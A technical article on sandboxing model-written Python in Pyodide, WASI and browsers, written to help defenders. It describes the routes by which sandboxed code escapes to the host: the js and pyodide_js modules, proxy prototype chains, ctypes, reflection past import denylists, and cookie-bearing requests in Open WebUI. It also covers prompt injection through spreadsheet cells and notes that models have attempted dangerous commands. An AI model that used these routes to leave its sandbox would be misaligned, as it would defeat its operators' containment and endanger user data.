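# Running model-written Python in Pyodide and other WebAssembly interpreters

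## Why agents run Python inside WebAssembly, and what WebAssembly isolates

Pyodide is a build of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, that runs inside a web browser or another JavaScript program. Its developers compile CPython's C source code to WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable binary instruction format. A Wasm program can access only its own memory and call only the functions supplied by its host, which is the program that loads it, such as a browser page. Chatham (2025) reports in *PEP 776*, one of the Python project's formal design documents, that hundreds of thousands of students have learned Python through Pyodide. Application developers also use Pyodide and other Python interpreters compiled to Wasm to run code that a language model has just written.

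When a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks which region grew fastest, the model might write ten lines of Python that load the file, group the rows by region and print a ranking. The application then has to run that code. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes the same sequence for a bar chart. The application adds context to the user's prompt and sends it to the model, the model returns Python, and the application executes the Python on its own server and gives the user the chart. Executing the code is the risky step because no person has read it.

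Some agents, which are systems in which a model acts through software tools, routinely run Python that the model writes. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, part of the documentation for the smolagents library, recommends that a model write its actions as code instead of as lists of tool names and arguments, because code can nest one call inside another and keep a result in a variable for later. An agent that follows this advice may run new Python at every step.

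### Who might make the code harmful

The model may write harmful code by mistake. Hugging Face rates this risk as low, but reports that models have attempted potentially dangerous commands while trying to help. Someone could also tamper with a model so that it writes harmful code, though Hugging Face considers this a theoretical possibility for well-known models on secure infrastructure. If the agent is open to the public, a hostile user can try to prompt it to write any code they want.

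Prompt injection is harder to anticipate. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which an attacker types deceptive instructions to the model, from indirect injection, in which the model reads them in outside material such as an email. In the spreadsheet case, a cell in row 900 might contain instructions to the model that the user who uploaded the file may not know about. The paper treats indirect injection as the greater risk in practice because it can come from so many sources.

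The application cannot determine from the ten lines which of these causes produced them, so its developers have to plan for all of them. The damage depends on what the code can reach. It might read files, or secrets such as database passwords that the application keeps in its environment. It might open network connections to send those secrets out or reach internal services that trust the server. It might also use up the machine's resources. Hugging Face gives the example of code that is allowed to use an ordinary imaging library and saves thousands of pictures to the hard drive.

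Python's built-in `exec()` is the quickest way to run model-written code, but it doesn't isolate it. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) points out that running a generated program gives it the privileges of its environment. Security engineers call this ambient authority, because the code gets its access from the process it runs in without anyone explicitly granting it. Scanning the code for dangerous names helps little. NVIDIA warns that a filter that catches one route to the operating system can miss another, such as one through the internals of an installed library.

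Containers are the most common choice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). They isolate a process but share the host's operating-system kernel, so a single kernel flaw is enough for code to escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes. MicroVMs such as Firecracker provide stronger isolation by giving each workload its own kernel, but according to NVIDIA they take a lot of computing resources and engineering time.

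*SideKernel* (2026) puts Wasm in a different class from both, among systems whose boundary lies inside a language runtime. The sandbox can therefore be a library, with no separate Python service or container for the developer to operate. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) counts this among Pyodide's attractions. If the code runs in the user's browser, the server doesn't have to run it. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, wanted a sandbox for his open-source data tools that would install along with an ordinary Python package. He also wanted limits on memory and processor time, strict control over files and network, and host functions, which are functions outside the sandbox that the application deliberately lets sandboxed code call. The sandbox would be of little use to him without host functions, but they are in tension with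 the other requirements because hostile code can try to exploit each one.

### What a Wasm module can touch

A Wasm program arrives as a module, a binary file that contains its functions and declares how much memory it needs. When the host starts the module, the runtime sets aside one block of bytes for it, called linear memory. Every memory address the module uses is counted from the start of that block. If the block is 65,536 bytes long, the module can read bytes 0 to 65,535. Trying to read byte 65,536 causes a trap, which stops execution immediately and reports the error to the host. Under the W3C's *WebAssembly Specification*, the module cannot catch the trap and continue. The module cannot read a password stored elsewhere in the host's memory, because none of the addresses it can use refer to that location.

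Wasmtime, which runs Wasm outside the browser, by default relies on the processor's memory protection to catch out-of-bounds accesses instead of checking every address in software. According to Wasmtime's *Security*, it also puts a 2 GB guard region before each linear memory, in case a bug in its compiler turns a large address into a negative one.

Wasm restricts jumps and calls as well. When a module loads, it must declare the functions it can call, and it cannot rewrite its code while running. Return addresses are stored on a stack the module cannot access. WebAssembly's *Security* explains that these rules prevent attacks that inject machine code into a running program.

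WebAssembly's core instruction set has no instructions for opening a file, reading a clock or sending a packet. To do any of these, a module has to import a function from its host, and the W3C specification lets each host define which functions it provides. A module with no imports can only compute, which includes sorting a list, inverting a matrix or looping forever, and leave its result where the host can read it.

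W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* (2026) includes an example of a module that imports two functions by name. The web page supplies both functions; one prints "hello" and the other prints "world!". The module contains only the functions' names, and the page determines what they do. If the page leaves one out, the module does not start. If the page supplied a second function that sent a message to a server, the module could send that message without any change to its own code.

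Each import adds to what the code can do, sometimes by more than its name suggests. Wasmtime filters even printed text sent to a terminal, because certain control sequences can make some terminals write files or execute commands. In the spreadsheet case, the user wants the code to have a function that reads the uploaded file. A function that fetches any web address would also be useful, perhaps for exchange rates. If the host provides both functions, ten lines of hostile code can send the sales figures to a stranger.

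*Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPro, a system that runs model-written programs in a Wasm sandbox and gives them a single function for calling outside services. Each call must be labelled as a read or a write, and the runtime checks that label against the service's own. Everything a program does to the outside world therefore passes through that one function. The drawback is that these programs get no threads, file access or networking of their own, which ordinary Python code often relies on.

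### Two ways to give Python an operating system

A compiler can turn a C or Rust program directly into a Wasm module. Python is hard to compile this way, Willison explains, because a Python program can build new Python code as text and run it, which requires a full interpreter at run time. Developers usually compile the interpreter instead. CPython is written in C, and the compiled module can run whatever Python code it receives. The model's code is stored in linear memory as data, alongside the lists and dictionaries it creates.

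CPython also needs an operating system. It loads its standard library from files, reads the clock and writes to the screen. A Wasm build of it therefore needs imports, and someone has to supply substitutes for the missing system functions. This matters for security because the Wasm runtime only handles calls from the module as a whole. It can't distinguish calls the interpreter makes for its own operation from calls caused by the model's code. Unless something in between prevents it, the model's code may be able to reach any import available to the interpreter.

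Emscripten, a compiler toolchain for C and C++, generates the stand-ins in JavaScript. According to Chatham, it outputs a Wasm file with the compiled code and a JavaScript file that loads it and implements the system calls, including the file system. In the browser, that file system normally exists only in memory. Under Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, the same layer can connect Python to real directories. Pyodide's command-line version uses this to give Python access to the whole host file system, so that ordinary Python virtual environments work.

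CPython's own source code can be compiled into a plain Emscripten build, which Python 3.14 supports at tier 3, the lowest official level. Pyodide adds compiled packages and a bridge that lets Python and JavaScript use each other's objects and functions.

WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of system functions that standalone runtimes such as Wasmtime implement, with no need for JavaScript. WASI's *Security* contrasts it with Linux and Windows, where a process inherits its user's access to files and the network unless it is further restricted. A WASI program starts with no such access. In the WASI version that CPython uses, the host opens chosen directories in advance and gives the program a reference to each. The program can read files only through those references and cannot request access to anything else.

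CPython has supported WASI since version 3.11, and *PEP 816* (Cannon, 2025) records its promotion to tier 2 in version 3.13. CPython's build notes, *Python WASI (wasm32-wasi) build*, give Wasmtime as an example runtime. Versions 3.11 to 3.14 all target WASI 0.1. WASI 0.2 added support for network sockets, but the Python developers skipped it for lack of time and chose to go straight to 0.3. Some of Python's limitations under WASI are therefore unfinished work, even if they also have security benefits.

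The interpreter does not have to be CPython. Willison used MicroPython, a small Python implementation for microcontrollers, after finding that Pyodide does not support use inside a server-side Python program. His module is 362 KB, including the C code that connects it to host functions.

Pyodide's isolation depends largely on which JavaScript host loads it. In a browser page, it runs under the browser's restrictions, including the same-origin policy, which limits what a page from one site can read from another. Tokarev and Pearl point out that Node.js normally lets JavaScript use files, processes and environment variables without permission, while Deno, another JavaScript runtime, requires explicit permission for each.

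| Interpreter | Host | What limits the code's reach beyond its own memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pyodide | Browser page | The browser's rules for web pages |
| Pyodide | Node.js process | What the application exposes to Python; behind that, the operating-system rights of the process |
| Pyodide | Deno process | What the application exposes to Python; behind that, the permissions given to Deno at start |
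| CPython built for WASI | Wasmtime | The directories and other resources the application grants |
| MicroPython | Wasmtime, inside a Python application | The host functions the application exposes |

### Protecting memory and limiting authority

Every arrangement in the table protects the host's memory in the same way, by using Wasm to stop the module from reading or overwriting it. The arrangements differ in what the code can get the host to do. Wasm does not limit what the host's functions do when the module calls them, so if a host supplies a function that runs shell commands, the module can run shell commands without failing a bounds check.

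Under the W3C JavaScript standard, a module can access only the objects and functions the host provides, so it is "bound to the same constraints as JavaScript". This is reassuring in a browser tab, because browsers treat the JavaScript on every page as untrusted. On a company's server, however, the JavaScript in a Node.js process may be able to read the customer database, in which case the same constraints offer little protection. Tokarev and Pearl, who reported escapes from seven products built on Pyodide, also distinguish isolated memory from the calls a host makes available. An escape here means that sandboxed code gains abilities on the host that the application did not mean to give it, which can happen without any flaw in Wasm.

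WASI's documentation claims that its sandboxing is stronger than typical process isolation by the operating system. This is fair for initial access, because a WASI program starts with none, regardless of what the host process is allowed to do. But the claim also depends on the runtime having no serious bugs, and Wasmtime's developers take precautions in case it does. Besides using the guard region, they clear a module's memory after use where they can, so that a bug elsewhere is less likely to leak one program's data to the next. The W3C also warns about side channels, in which code infers secrets from the hardware's behaviour, and leaves the host to deal with them.

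Wasm allows endless loops, so the host has to limit processor time. Wasmtime can give a module a fixed allowance of operations, called fuel, and stop it when the fuel runs out. Willison set his default at 20 million units but says he is not confident in that figure because the units are hard to relate to real work. Memory is easier to limit because Wasmtime can cap it directly.

Bounds checks apply only at the edge of linear memory, so a faulty C program can still damage its own data inside it. *WADE* (Campestrini, Zanero and Kirda, 2026) lists protections that native programs usually have and Wasm modules lack, such as read-only data, a randomised memory layout and unmapped gaps that would make a stray write crash. Without read-only data, everything in linear memory stays writable. CPython and large parts of many scientific packages are written in C, and a bug in any of that code could let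 one object overwrite its neighbour. If an application keeps a single interpreter running for several users, the overwritten data may belong to another user. The same weakness affects an import denylist, a list of Python modules that an application blocks before running untrusted code, if the application enforces it in Python, because the list is then stored in the same memory as the untrusted code.

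Willison's module contains 78 lines of C that a coding agent wrote. He reasons that if the code is fatally flawed, the worst outcome is that execution fails with an exception. He is right as far as the host's memory is concerned, but Campestrini and colleagues describe corrupted modules that keep running, with calls diverted to other functions of a matching type. Such a module still has access to every import the host gave it.

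## How Pyodide lets Python call the host's JavaScript

In Pyodide, the functions the host supplies to the interpreter are written in JavaScript. yosefk's *"Enabling" C threads in a Python / Wasm environment* describes Pyodide's CPython as a C program running inside a JavaScript array. This is close to literally true, because JavaScript can treat the interpreter's whole linear memory as an array of bytes. Tokarev and Pearl explain that the JavaScript Emscripten generates uses this array to pass data in and out. Python can't access JavaScript's memory this way, so it has to call a JavaScript function instead.

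### The layers of Pyodide

Pyodide's core is a Wasm binary that contains CPython and the C libraries it depends on. JavaScript generated by Emscripten starts the binary and provides the services it would normally get from an operating system. This JavaScript also includes a dynamic loader, which adds compiled packages to a running interpreter. According to Chatham, each run of the start-up code creates a complete copy of the runtime with its own address space, so an application can give every user a separate interpreter.

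The in-memory file system is part of the same generated JavaScript. Folders such as `/tmp` and `/home` look ordinary to Python programs, but the folders and their files are JavaScript objects. Pyodide keeps Python's standard library there as a zip archive, and CPython imports modules directly from it.

A plain Emscripten build of CPython has only these parts. Pyodide adds the bridge, which *PEP 818* (Chatham, 2025) calls a foreign-function interface, the general term for a language feature that calls code written in another language. The proposal would add the core of the bridge to CPython itself. In the online discussion of the proposal, another developer asked why the core had to be in CPython, and Chatham answered that most of it has to be C code linked into the interpreter. An application therefore can't remove the bridge by deleting a Python package.

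### Writing a file and fetching a web address

Suppose that the code in the spreadsheet example saves a total:

```python
open("/tmp/total.txt", "w").write("4200")
```

CPython passes the write to its C library. The C library passes it to Emscripten's JavaScript, which stores the four characters in the in-memory file system. Nothing reaches the disk, and in a browser the file is gone once the user closes the page.

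The application's developer can change where the file goes without editing that line. Pyodide's *JavaScript API* lists several alternative file systems that an application can attach to a folder. One saves files in the browser's database, and another connects the folder to a real directory under Node.js. A browser page can also attach a real folder that the user has picked. If the developer had attached a real directory at `/tmp`, the same Python would write to the disk, and the path would look the same.

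The second line fetches exchange rates:

```python
response = await pyfetch("rates.json")
```

On a desktop computer, Python would open a network socket to make a web request. Pyodide has no working sockets, so it provides `pyfetch`, which Pyodide's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a wrapper for `fetch`, the function that scripts on a web page use to make requests. The bridge converts the Python string to a JavaScript string and calls `fetch`, which immediately returns a promise, JavaScript's placeholder for a result that isn't ready yet. The bridge then wraps the promise in an object that Python can `await`. Python pauses until the server replies, then receives an object from which it can read the text or data.

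The browser treats this web request as coming from the page, with the page's permissions and limits. `pyfetch` doesn't check the address. The request uses a function that belongs to the host, whereas the file write went to a structure that exists only for Python's use.

### How values cross the bridge

Pyodide's *Type translations* describes two ways of passing a value between Python and JavaScript. Converting the value creates an equivalent one in the other language, while proxying it creates an object that forwards each operation to the original. Pyodide automatically converts only values that can't change, such as strings and numbers. It proxies lists, so a JavaScript function that sorts a Python list sorts the original. If Pyodide converted the list, the function would sort a copy and leave the original unchanged.

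The version of the bridge that Chatham proposes for CPython follows these rules:

| Python value | What JavaScript receives | What Python gets if JavaScript returns it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| String or boolean | String or boolean | An equal value |
| Integer below 2^53 | Number | The same integer |
| Larger integer | BigInt, JavaScript's type for large integers | An equal integer |
| Floating-point number | Number | An equal number, though 3.0 returns as the integer 3 |
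| `None` | `undefined` | `None` |
| List, dictionary, tuple, function and most other objects | Proxy | The original object |

Python can also hold a proxy for a JavaScript object. Reading an attribute of the proxy reads the object's property, `len()` returns the object's length, and calling the proxy calls the underlying function. Assigning to an attribute changes the JavaScript object.

Because of these rules, a programmer or model can make mistakes by translating JavaScript too literally. For example, `fetch` accepts an object of options, which can be used to send data instead of requesting it. If the caller passes a Python dictionary, `fetch` ignores the options because the dictionary arrives as a proxy. The caller has to convert the dictionary first or write the options as keyword arguments, which the bridge gathers into a JavaScript object.

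Memory is also a complication because each language has its own garbage collector, the part of a runtime that frees objects no longer in use. Neither collector can measure how much memory the other's objects occupy. In Chatham's example, a Python program repeatedly passes a 4 MB image to JavaScript for drawing. When the bridge destroyed each temporary proxy at the end of the call, memory use stayed at 57 MB. When he left this to JavaScript's garbage collector, the Wasm memory grew over several minutes to its 4 GB maximum and the program failed. The bridge therefore destroys such proxies as soon as the call returns or, if the function returned a promise, once the promise has finished.

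### Exposing a tool to an agent

Python can import the host's JavaScript as if it were a Python module. Pyodide's *Python API* lists two such modules that are present by default. The `js` module is JavaScript's global scope, the objects and functions that any script in that environment can use. In a browser it includes the page itself, so `js.document.title = "New window title"` changes the page's title. Its contents are different under Node.js. The `pyodide_js` module is the JavaScript side of Pyodide, and according to Pyodide's *Change Log*, Python can call the same package-loading functions through it that JavaScript can.

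An application can also register a module of its own. Suppose that an agent needs exchange rates to compare sales in different countries. Instead of offering it `fetch`, the developer could write this in JavaScript:

```javascript
const tools = {
  exchange_rate: async (code) => {
    if (!["EUR", "GBP", "JPY"].includes(code)) {
      throw new Error("Unsupported currency");
    }
    const reply = await fetch("/rates/" + code);
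    const data = await reply.json();
    return data.rate;
  },
};
pyodide.registerJsModule("tools", tools);
```

The model's Python then needs only two lines:

```python
from tools import exchange_rate
rate = await exchange_rate("EUR")
```

The bridge converts `"EUR"` to a JavaScript string. The function checks it against the list, requests the rate from the application's server and returns a number, which the bridge converts to a Python number. If the model's code passes an unsupported currency, the function throws an error, which the bridge raises as a Python exception.

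The host chooses the address here, and Python can only choose one of three strings. Code that follows a malicious instruction in the spreadsheet can't use this tool to post the sales figures to a stranger's server. If the code passed in a list of figures, the list would arrive as a proxy, match none of the three strings and cause an error. The tool also returns a plain number instead of the server's whole reply, so Python gets a copy of one value and no new JavaScript object.

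Registering a module leaves `js` and `pyodide_js` available, so unless the developer restricts them, the model's code can still call `fetch` directly. Python can also change the registered object itself. Pyodide's guide shows Python assigning a new value inside a registered module and JavaScript reading that value back. If the application also used `tools.exchange_rate`, untrusted Python could replace the function and the application would call the replacement. A developer can avoid that by registering an object that the rest of the application never uses.

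### Why Pyodide needs the bridge

Chatham compares the bridge to Python's `os` module, which gives Python programs access to the operating system. In a browser, a program has to call JavaScript to display anything, respond to a click or open a database. According to the Python Software Foundation's *The Python Language Summit 2025* (2025), he told Python's core developers that JavaScript is "the operating system of the Web" and argued that Python needs access to all of it.

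Asynchronous code, which does other work while it waits, also depends on the bridge. It needs an event loop, a scheduler that resumes each task when its result is ready. A JavaScript runtime has a single event loop that is always running, and Python code can't start or stop it. Pyodide therefore supplies a Python event loop that hands scheduling to JavaScript, so even a one-second wait relies on the host's timer.

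Chatham lists the web libraries `urllib3`, `aiohttp` and `httpx` and the plotting libraries Matplotlib and Bokeh among the packages that need the bridge to work in a JavaScript runtime. The developers of Emscripten-forge, a separate collection of packages for the same platform, had to write their own version of the bridge, which is slower and not fully compatible. Pyodide would therefore be of little use to most of its users without the bridge. But the bridge is a problem for developers who run untrusted code, because it is designed to give Python access to as much of the host as possible.

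### Three kinds of route to the host

The obvious way for Python to call the host's JavaScript is through Pyodide's documented JavaScript modules. `js` provides the host's global scope. `pyodide_js` provides controls over the interpreter, which the code can still reach if an application blocks only `js`. Vulners' vulnerability record *CVE-2026-25905* describes Python run through Pyodide as "not isolated from the rest of the JS code", which is accurate for the default configuration.

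Ordinary JavaScript objects provide another route. Each one has links to the built-in objects from which it inherits, and code that can read any property may be able to follow those links to the global environment. In *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, Borkent warns about this problem in a Clojure interpreter he maintains. That interpreter also gives untrusted code a limited set of host functions, but some of the default ones can read any property of a JavaScript value, and even a string is enough of a starting point. Pyodide is safer in this one respect because it copies strings into Python, and the copies have no such links. But a proxy exposes the properties its object inherits as well as the object's own. The `exchange_rate` function in the example is a proxied object, so it gives Python more than the ability to look up three currencies, even though the developer chose it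 carefully.

The remaining route is `ctypes`, the standard library module for calling C functions. In Pyodide, it can find functions compiled into the interpreter's own Wasm binary, including Emscripten functions that let C programs run JavaScript. Code that calls these functions through `ctypes` doesn't use the `js` module, and no bounds check fails because the binary is calling a function that its host deliberately supplied. Tokarev and Pearl found `ctypes` available in all seven products they tested.

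`ctypes` also has legitimate uses. Pyodide's release notes list its addition as an enhancement, and yosefk tried to use it to load a compiled library, as one would in desktop Python. The library failed to load because it used threads, which need a different kind of JavaScript array from the one that holds Pyodide's memory. CPython's WASI builds don't include `ctypes`.

### Why import denylists fail

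The products Tokarev and Pearl tested tried to close these routes mainly by blocking specific Python modules or functions. None of the products' blocklists included `ctypes`. Adding it would have helped, but it would not have fixed the deeper problems with listing forbidden imports.

Python lets a running program inspect its own objects, a feature called reflection. Starting from almost any value, a program can find other classes loaded in the interpreter, some of which hold references to modules or to the import system. Code can use these references to recover a blocked module without an import statement that a filter would notice. Tokarev and Pearl warn that the available references depend on the Python or Pyodide version and on which modules the application has loaded. Even after blocking every known path, a developer can't be sure that no others remain.

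Blocking a Python function may not stop code from doing what that function does, either. Many functions in Python's standard library are thin wrappers around C functions. If an application replaces a wrapper with one that raises an error, the C function is still in the binary, and Python code can find it using `ctypes`.

Pyodide also uses some of the modules that a cautious developer would want to ban. In Chatham's outline of the event loop, the method that schedules a delayed task imports the host's timer from the global scope each time it runs. A filter that blocked this import for all code would break delayed tasks. A filter that exempted Pyodide's own code would have to distinguish it from the model's code, inside an interpreter where the model's code can inspect both.

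### What `jsglobals` restricts

When an application loads Pyodide, it can use the official `jsglobals` option to choose the object that Python receives as `js`. The default is the real global scope. If a developer instead passes an object that contains only a timer and a logging function, `js.document` won't exist. This is better than an import filter because the object contains no hidden full version of the page for Python to recover.

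The `jsglobals` option changes what Python finds in one module. It doesn't create a separate JavaScript environment, so the timer and the logging function still belong to the host and link to its built-in objects. It also doesn't apply to `pyodide_js`, to modules that the application registers or to `ctypes`. Two of the seven products used `jsglobals` to restrict Python's access to JavaScript, and Tokarev and Pearl escaped from both with the help of `ctypes`.

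A developer who uses the option also has to supply everything legitimate code needs. If the object has no timer, asynchronous code that waits will fail. If it includes the host's `fetch`, the model's code can send data to any address the host can reach.

### Hardening the interpreter

Tokarev and Pearl recommend several changes to the interpreter itself. Each closes something different.

| Change | What it closes | What it leaves open |
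|---|---|---|
| Remove `ctypes` from the build | Python's ready-made way of calling compiled functions | The JavaScript modules and proxied objects |
| Strip unneeded exports from the Wasm binary | Access to the removed functions, even if code recovers `ctypes` | The bridge, and any risky function that the developer keeps |
| Allow only listed modules | Ordinary imports of everything else | Reflection, and whatever the permitted modules can reach |

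Removing `ctypes` is more effective than forbidding its import, since reflection can't recover a module that isn't there. A developer has to remove both the Python part of the module and the compiled part beneath it. This breaks packages that load their own compiled libraries through `ctypes`, which may not matter for an agent that only adds up columns of figures.

Exports are the functions that a Wasm binary makes available to outside code, and `ctypes` in Pyodide finds functions through the list of exports. A developer can leave out unneeded exports when linking the binary. This is the hardest of the three changes for Python code to undo, because it doesn't depend on any check written in Python. But the developer has to produce a custom build instead of using Pyodide's published files, and check that no compiled package needs a removed function. Tokarev and Pearl advise inspecting the binary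 that users actually receive, which means repeating the work with every upgrade.

A list of permitted modules is easier to maintain than a list of forbidden ones, because it also excludes modules the developer has never heard of. But it is still a check inside Python, with the same weakness to reflection. Useful packages make this weakness worse. An agent that analyses spreadsheets will probably need pandas, a large data-analysis library that holds references to many other modules.

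Even with all three changes, the bridge is still compiled into the interpreter. A developer who needs no network access or asynchronous code could use a plain Emscripten build of CPython, which currently has no bridge. The developer would lose Pyodide's packages, though, and would still have to inspect the exports. This option may not last, because Chatham's draft proposal aims to add the bridge to CPython 3.16.

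A browser page can also set a content security policy, a list of restrictions that the browser enforces, to forbid JavaScript from running text as new code. This blocks routes that end by running new JavaScript, including those through `ctypes`, but it doesn't stop Python from calling existing functions such as `fetch`. Pyodide's *Change Log* records that Pyodide works under such a policy as long as the page still permits Wasm.

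Tokarev and Pearl treat all restrictions inside Python as additional protection and recommend a separate boundary outside the interpreter, such as a container or a JavaScript runtime with few permissions. Their evidence supports this, because all seven products relied on restrictions in Python and code got past them in every one. Tokarev and Pearl didn't test a build with `ctypes` removed, the exports stripped and the modules limited to an approved list, so their results don't show how hard such a build would be to escape.

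### The maintainers' statements on untrusted code

Pyodide's maintainers have been more confident. In PEP 776, Chatham wrote that Emscripten gives users "a secure way" to run untrusted Python. At the 2025 summit, he told Python's core developers that many language-model projects use Pyodide to "run the nonsense that AI spits out, safely". The abstract of *Python Everywhere*, a July 2026 EuroPython talk on Pyodide, lists "safe code execution for AI" among Pyodide's uses.

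These statements are easier to defend for Pyodide in a browser page than in a Node.js process, where JavaScript is far less restricted. Chatham's statement about untrusted code doesn't distinguish between the two, even though the same document describes a version of Pyodide that can access the host's whole file system. PEP 776 also mostly concerns the plain Emscripten build, which has no bridge.

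Tokarev and Pearl published their findings on 7 August 2026. Chatham revised PEP 818 on 30 September, adding support for asynchronous code and for sharing blocks of data between the languages. The proposal's one-sentence security section describes Emscripten as one of the few "fully sandboxed platforms" for Python. The proposal includes no way to turn off the bridge for untrusted code.

Pyodide's releases have continued, and JupyterLite's *Changelog* records that this browser-based notebook has moved to Pyodide 314.0.6. Developers who upgrade still have to check which functions the binary exports, because the version number doesn't show this. In the next Pyodide release, Chatham plans to give the `js` module and the rest of the bridge new names while keeping the old ones working, so a denylist that covers only the old names will leave the new ones open.

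## Running model-written Python in the user's browser

When Pyodide runs in a browser page, it executes the model's code on the user's computer instead of on the provider's server. This protects the server well, but the user's protection depends on how the developer sets up the page.

### From the model's code to a chart

Suppose a user attaches `sales.csv` to a chat and asks for a chart of sales by region. In NVIDIA's published design for chart-drawing agents, the server inserts the model's code into a web page that loads Pyodide, then sends the page to the user. NVIDIA expects existing prompts to need little change because the code fits into a fixed template.

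The page then starts Pyodide. By default, Wasm runs on the page's main thread, which also responds to clicks and redraws the screen, so a long calculation can freeze the page. Pyodide's documentation suggests running it in a web worker, a background thread with its own global scope. A worker can't use the page's objects, so the page sends it the code and any data in a message, and the worker sends the result back the same way. Each worker needs its own copy of the interpreter and runs one script at a time.

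Python also needs the user's file, but scripts in a browser can't open a file on disk by its path, so the page copies the contents into Pyodide's in-memory file system. If the user picks the file on the page, the contents can reach Python without passing through a server. Open WebUI, a chat application that organisations host themselves, sends the attachment to the server first. According to Open WebUI's *Python Code Execution*, Pyodide then fetches it into a folder called `/mnt/uploads/`. The application adds a note about this folder to the model's instructions.

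Before running the code, Open WebUI reads the import statements and loads the packages the code needs. Printed text is easy to return, because Pyodide can pass each line to a JavaScript function set by the application. Charts take more work to return. On NVIDIA's page, the code must store the chart in a variable called `fig`, which the page converts to JSON, a plain-text data format, and draws. In Open WebUI, the code prints the image as a long string of characters. The application detects the string, uploads the image to the server and replaces the string with a link.

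In NVIDIA's design, the process ends when the user sees the chart. Open WebUI can also send the printed text and the link back to the model, which can then write an answer about them or correct an error and try again.

### Open WebUI, ChatGPT and Claude

Open WebUI runs Python in two ways. Each block of Python in a chat has a Run button below it, which was the only option that Open WebUI's documentation described in December 2024. The newer Code Interpreter lets the model run code during its answer without waiting for a click. Both use Pyodide unless an administrator chooses otherwise. The worker stays alive between runs, so later code can use variables and files from earlier runs.

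Open WebUI's documentation now labels Pyodide a legacy engine and warns that a future release may deprecate it. For serious work, the documentation recommends Open Terminal, a separate tool with shell access and the full range of Python packages.

ChatGPT's canvas, a side panel where the user and the model edit a document or program together, runs Python in the browser. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT Canvas can make API requests now, but it's complicated*, tested the feature on its release and found that it used Pyodide. The code could contact any server that accepted requests from other sites, but it couldn't see files the user had uploaded to the chat. ChatGPT's older Code Interpreter, which ran on OpenAI's servers, could read uploaded files but had no network access.

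OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* still describes Python as running directly in the browser when the user presses a button, though it doesn't name Pyodide. Enterprise workspace administrators can now control code execution and network access separately. By default, execution is on and network access is off.

Claude's analysis tool also ran code in the user's browser, but the code was JavaScript, so it needed no Python interpreter. Anthropic's *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* presented it as a way to get exact answers from files such as spreadsheets. In November 2025, Anthropic added a note that a more powerful code execution feature was replacing it. Willison (2025) had already examined the replacement in *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter*. It runs Python and Node.js in a Linux container on a server. The container had 9 GB of memory and could install ordinary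 Python packages. According to Anthropic's help pages, the container can connect by default only to approved package managers and similar services.

Anthropic and Open WebUI both explain the change by pointing to what the newer tools can do, such as creating downloadable files or running shell commands. Neither presents it as a response to a security failure. A browser may be too limited for the work people now give to agents.

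### What the browser enforces

Browsers run page code in operating-system processes with few privileges. A page can't read the user's documents or turn on the webcam without permission, and Python in Pyodide has the same limits. NVIDIA relies on this sandbox to protect the user's device. A harmful script also can't reach the provider's server process or the memory of another user's browser.

Browsers also separate websites by origin, which is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address, such as `https`, `chat.example.com` and 443. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy* explains that the same-origin policy prevents a page from one origin from reading a user's email on another. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* notes that the policy generally controls a script's access to content from other origins. It is much less strict about sending requests, which is a problem if a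 request contains the user's data.

Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) lets a server add headers that allow pages from other origins to read its replies. Willison's canvas code could read data only from servers with suitable CORS headers. That restriction protects the servers but does little to stop data from leaving the browser, because an attacker can collect stolen data on a server that accepts requests from everyone.

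Neither protection distinguishes the model's Python from the site's own JavaScript. When Python sends the site a request through the page's JavaScript, the browser attaches the session cookie, which identifies the signed-in user. The code can then read and change anything on the site that the user can. If it runs on the main thread, it can also alter the page, for instance by adding a fake password prompt.

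Open WebUI had this flaw until version 0.10.0. *CVE-2026-59214* (2026), a record published on 9 July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 7.3 out of 10. Pyodide ran in a worker on Open WebUI's own origin, and Python code could call the browser's request functions through the bridge. Code from a shared chat could therefore act with the account of anyone who clicked Run. If that person was an administrator, the code could then run programs on the server.

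NVIDIA says moving execution to the browser prevents contamination between users. That is true of their memory and processes, but the Open WebUI flaw let one user's code act through another user's account and then reach the server that browser execution was supposed to protect. NVIDIA's comparison covers the server, other users and the user's device, but not the user's account on the site.

The user's network is exposed too. Educated Guesswork points out that a browser may be able to connect to machines that a firewall shields from outside attackers, and that some of those machines don't require a login. These might include a printer, a router or a company wiki. The same-origin policy usually prevents a script from reading their replies, but it doesn't prevent every attack.

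### Separating the code from the user's account

A worker is a good start because Python running there can't alter the page or read its variables. But a worker normally has the same origin as the page that created it, so its requests can still carry the user's cookie. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3590* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, says that Python in Open WebUI's worker had the same access as JavaScript written into the page. This slightly overstates the worker's access to the page, but it is accurate for requests to the server.

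Open WebUI fixed the flaw with an iframe, which is a web page embedded in another page. The HTML standard lets a developer restrict an iframe with the `sandbox` attribute:

```html
<iframe sandbox="allow-scripts"
        src="https://run.example.net/python.html"></iframe>
```

WHATWG's *The iframe element* explains that the `sandbox` attribute disables scripts and forms and gives the content an opaque origin, which matches no other origin. Pyodide needs scripts, so the `allow-scripts` keyword is used to turn them back on. According to OSV, requests from Open WebUI's frame to the application no longer carry the cookie, and the browser blocks them. Python can still use the bridge, but it reaches only the frame's JavaScript, which has no access to the surrounding page.

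A second keyword, `allow-same-origin`, gives the frame its real origin back. WHATWG warns that if the surrounding page has the same origin and scripts are enabled, the embedded page can remove the `sandbox` attribute and reload itself without restrictions. Open WebUI made this mistake in another feature, which previewed HTML files. GitLab's advisory says that the preview always used both keywords on the application's own origin, so the frame provided no isolation. Open WebUI had a user setting for `allow-same-origin`, off by default, but DevGuard reports that the preview code ignored it.

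WHATWG also recommends serving hostile content from a separate domain, as in the example above. If an attacker persuades the user to open the embedded page directly, the iframe's `sandbox` attribute has no effect, but a page on a separate domain still wouldn't have the user's session with the main site.

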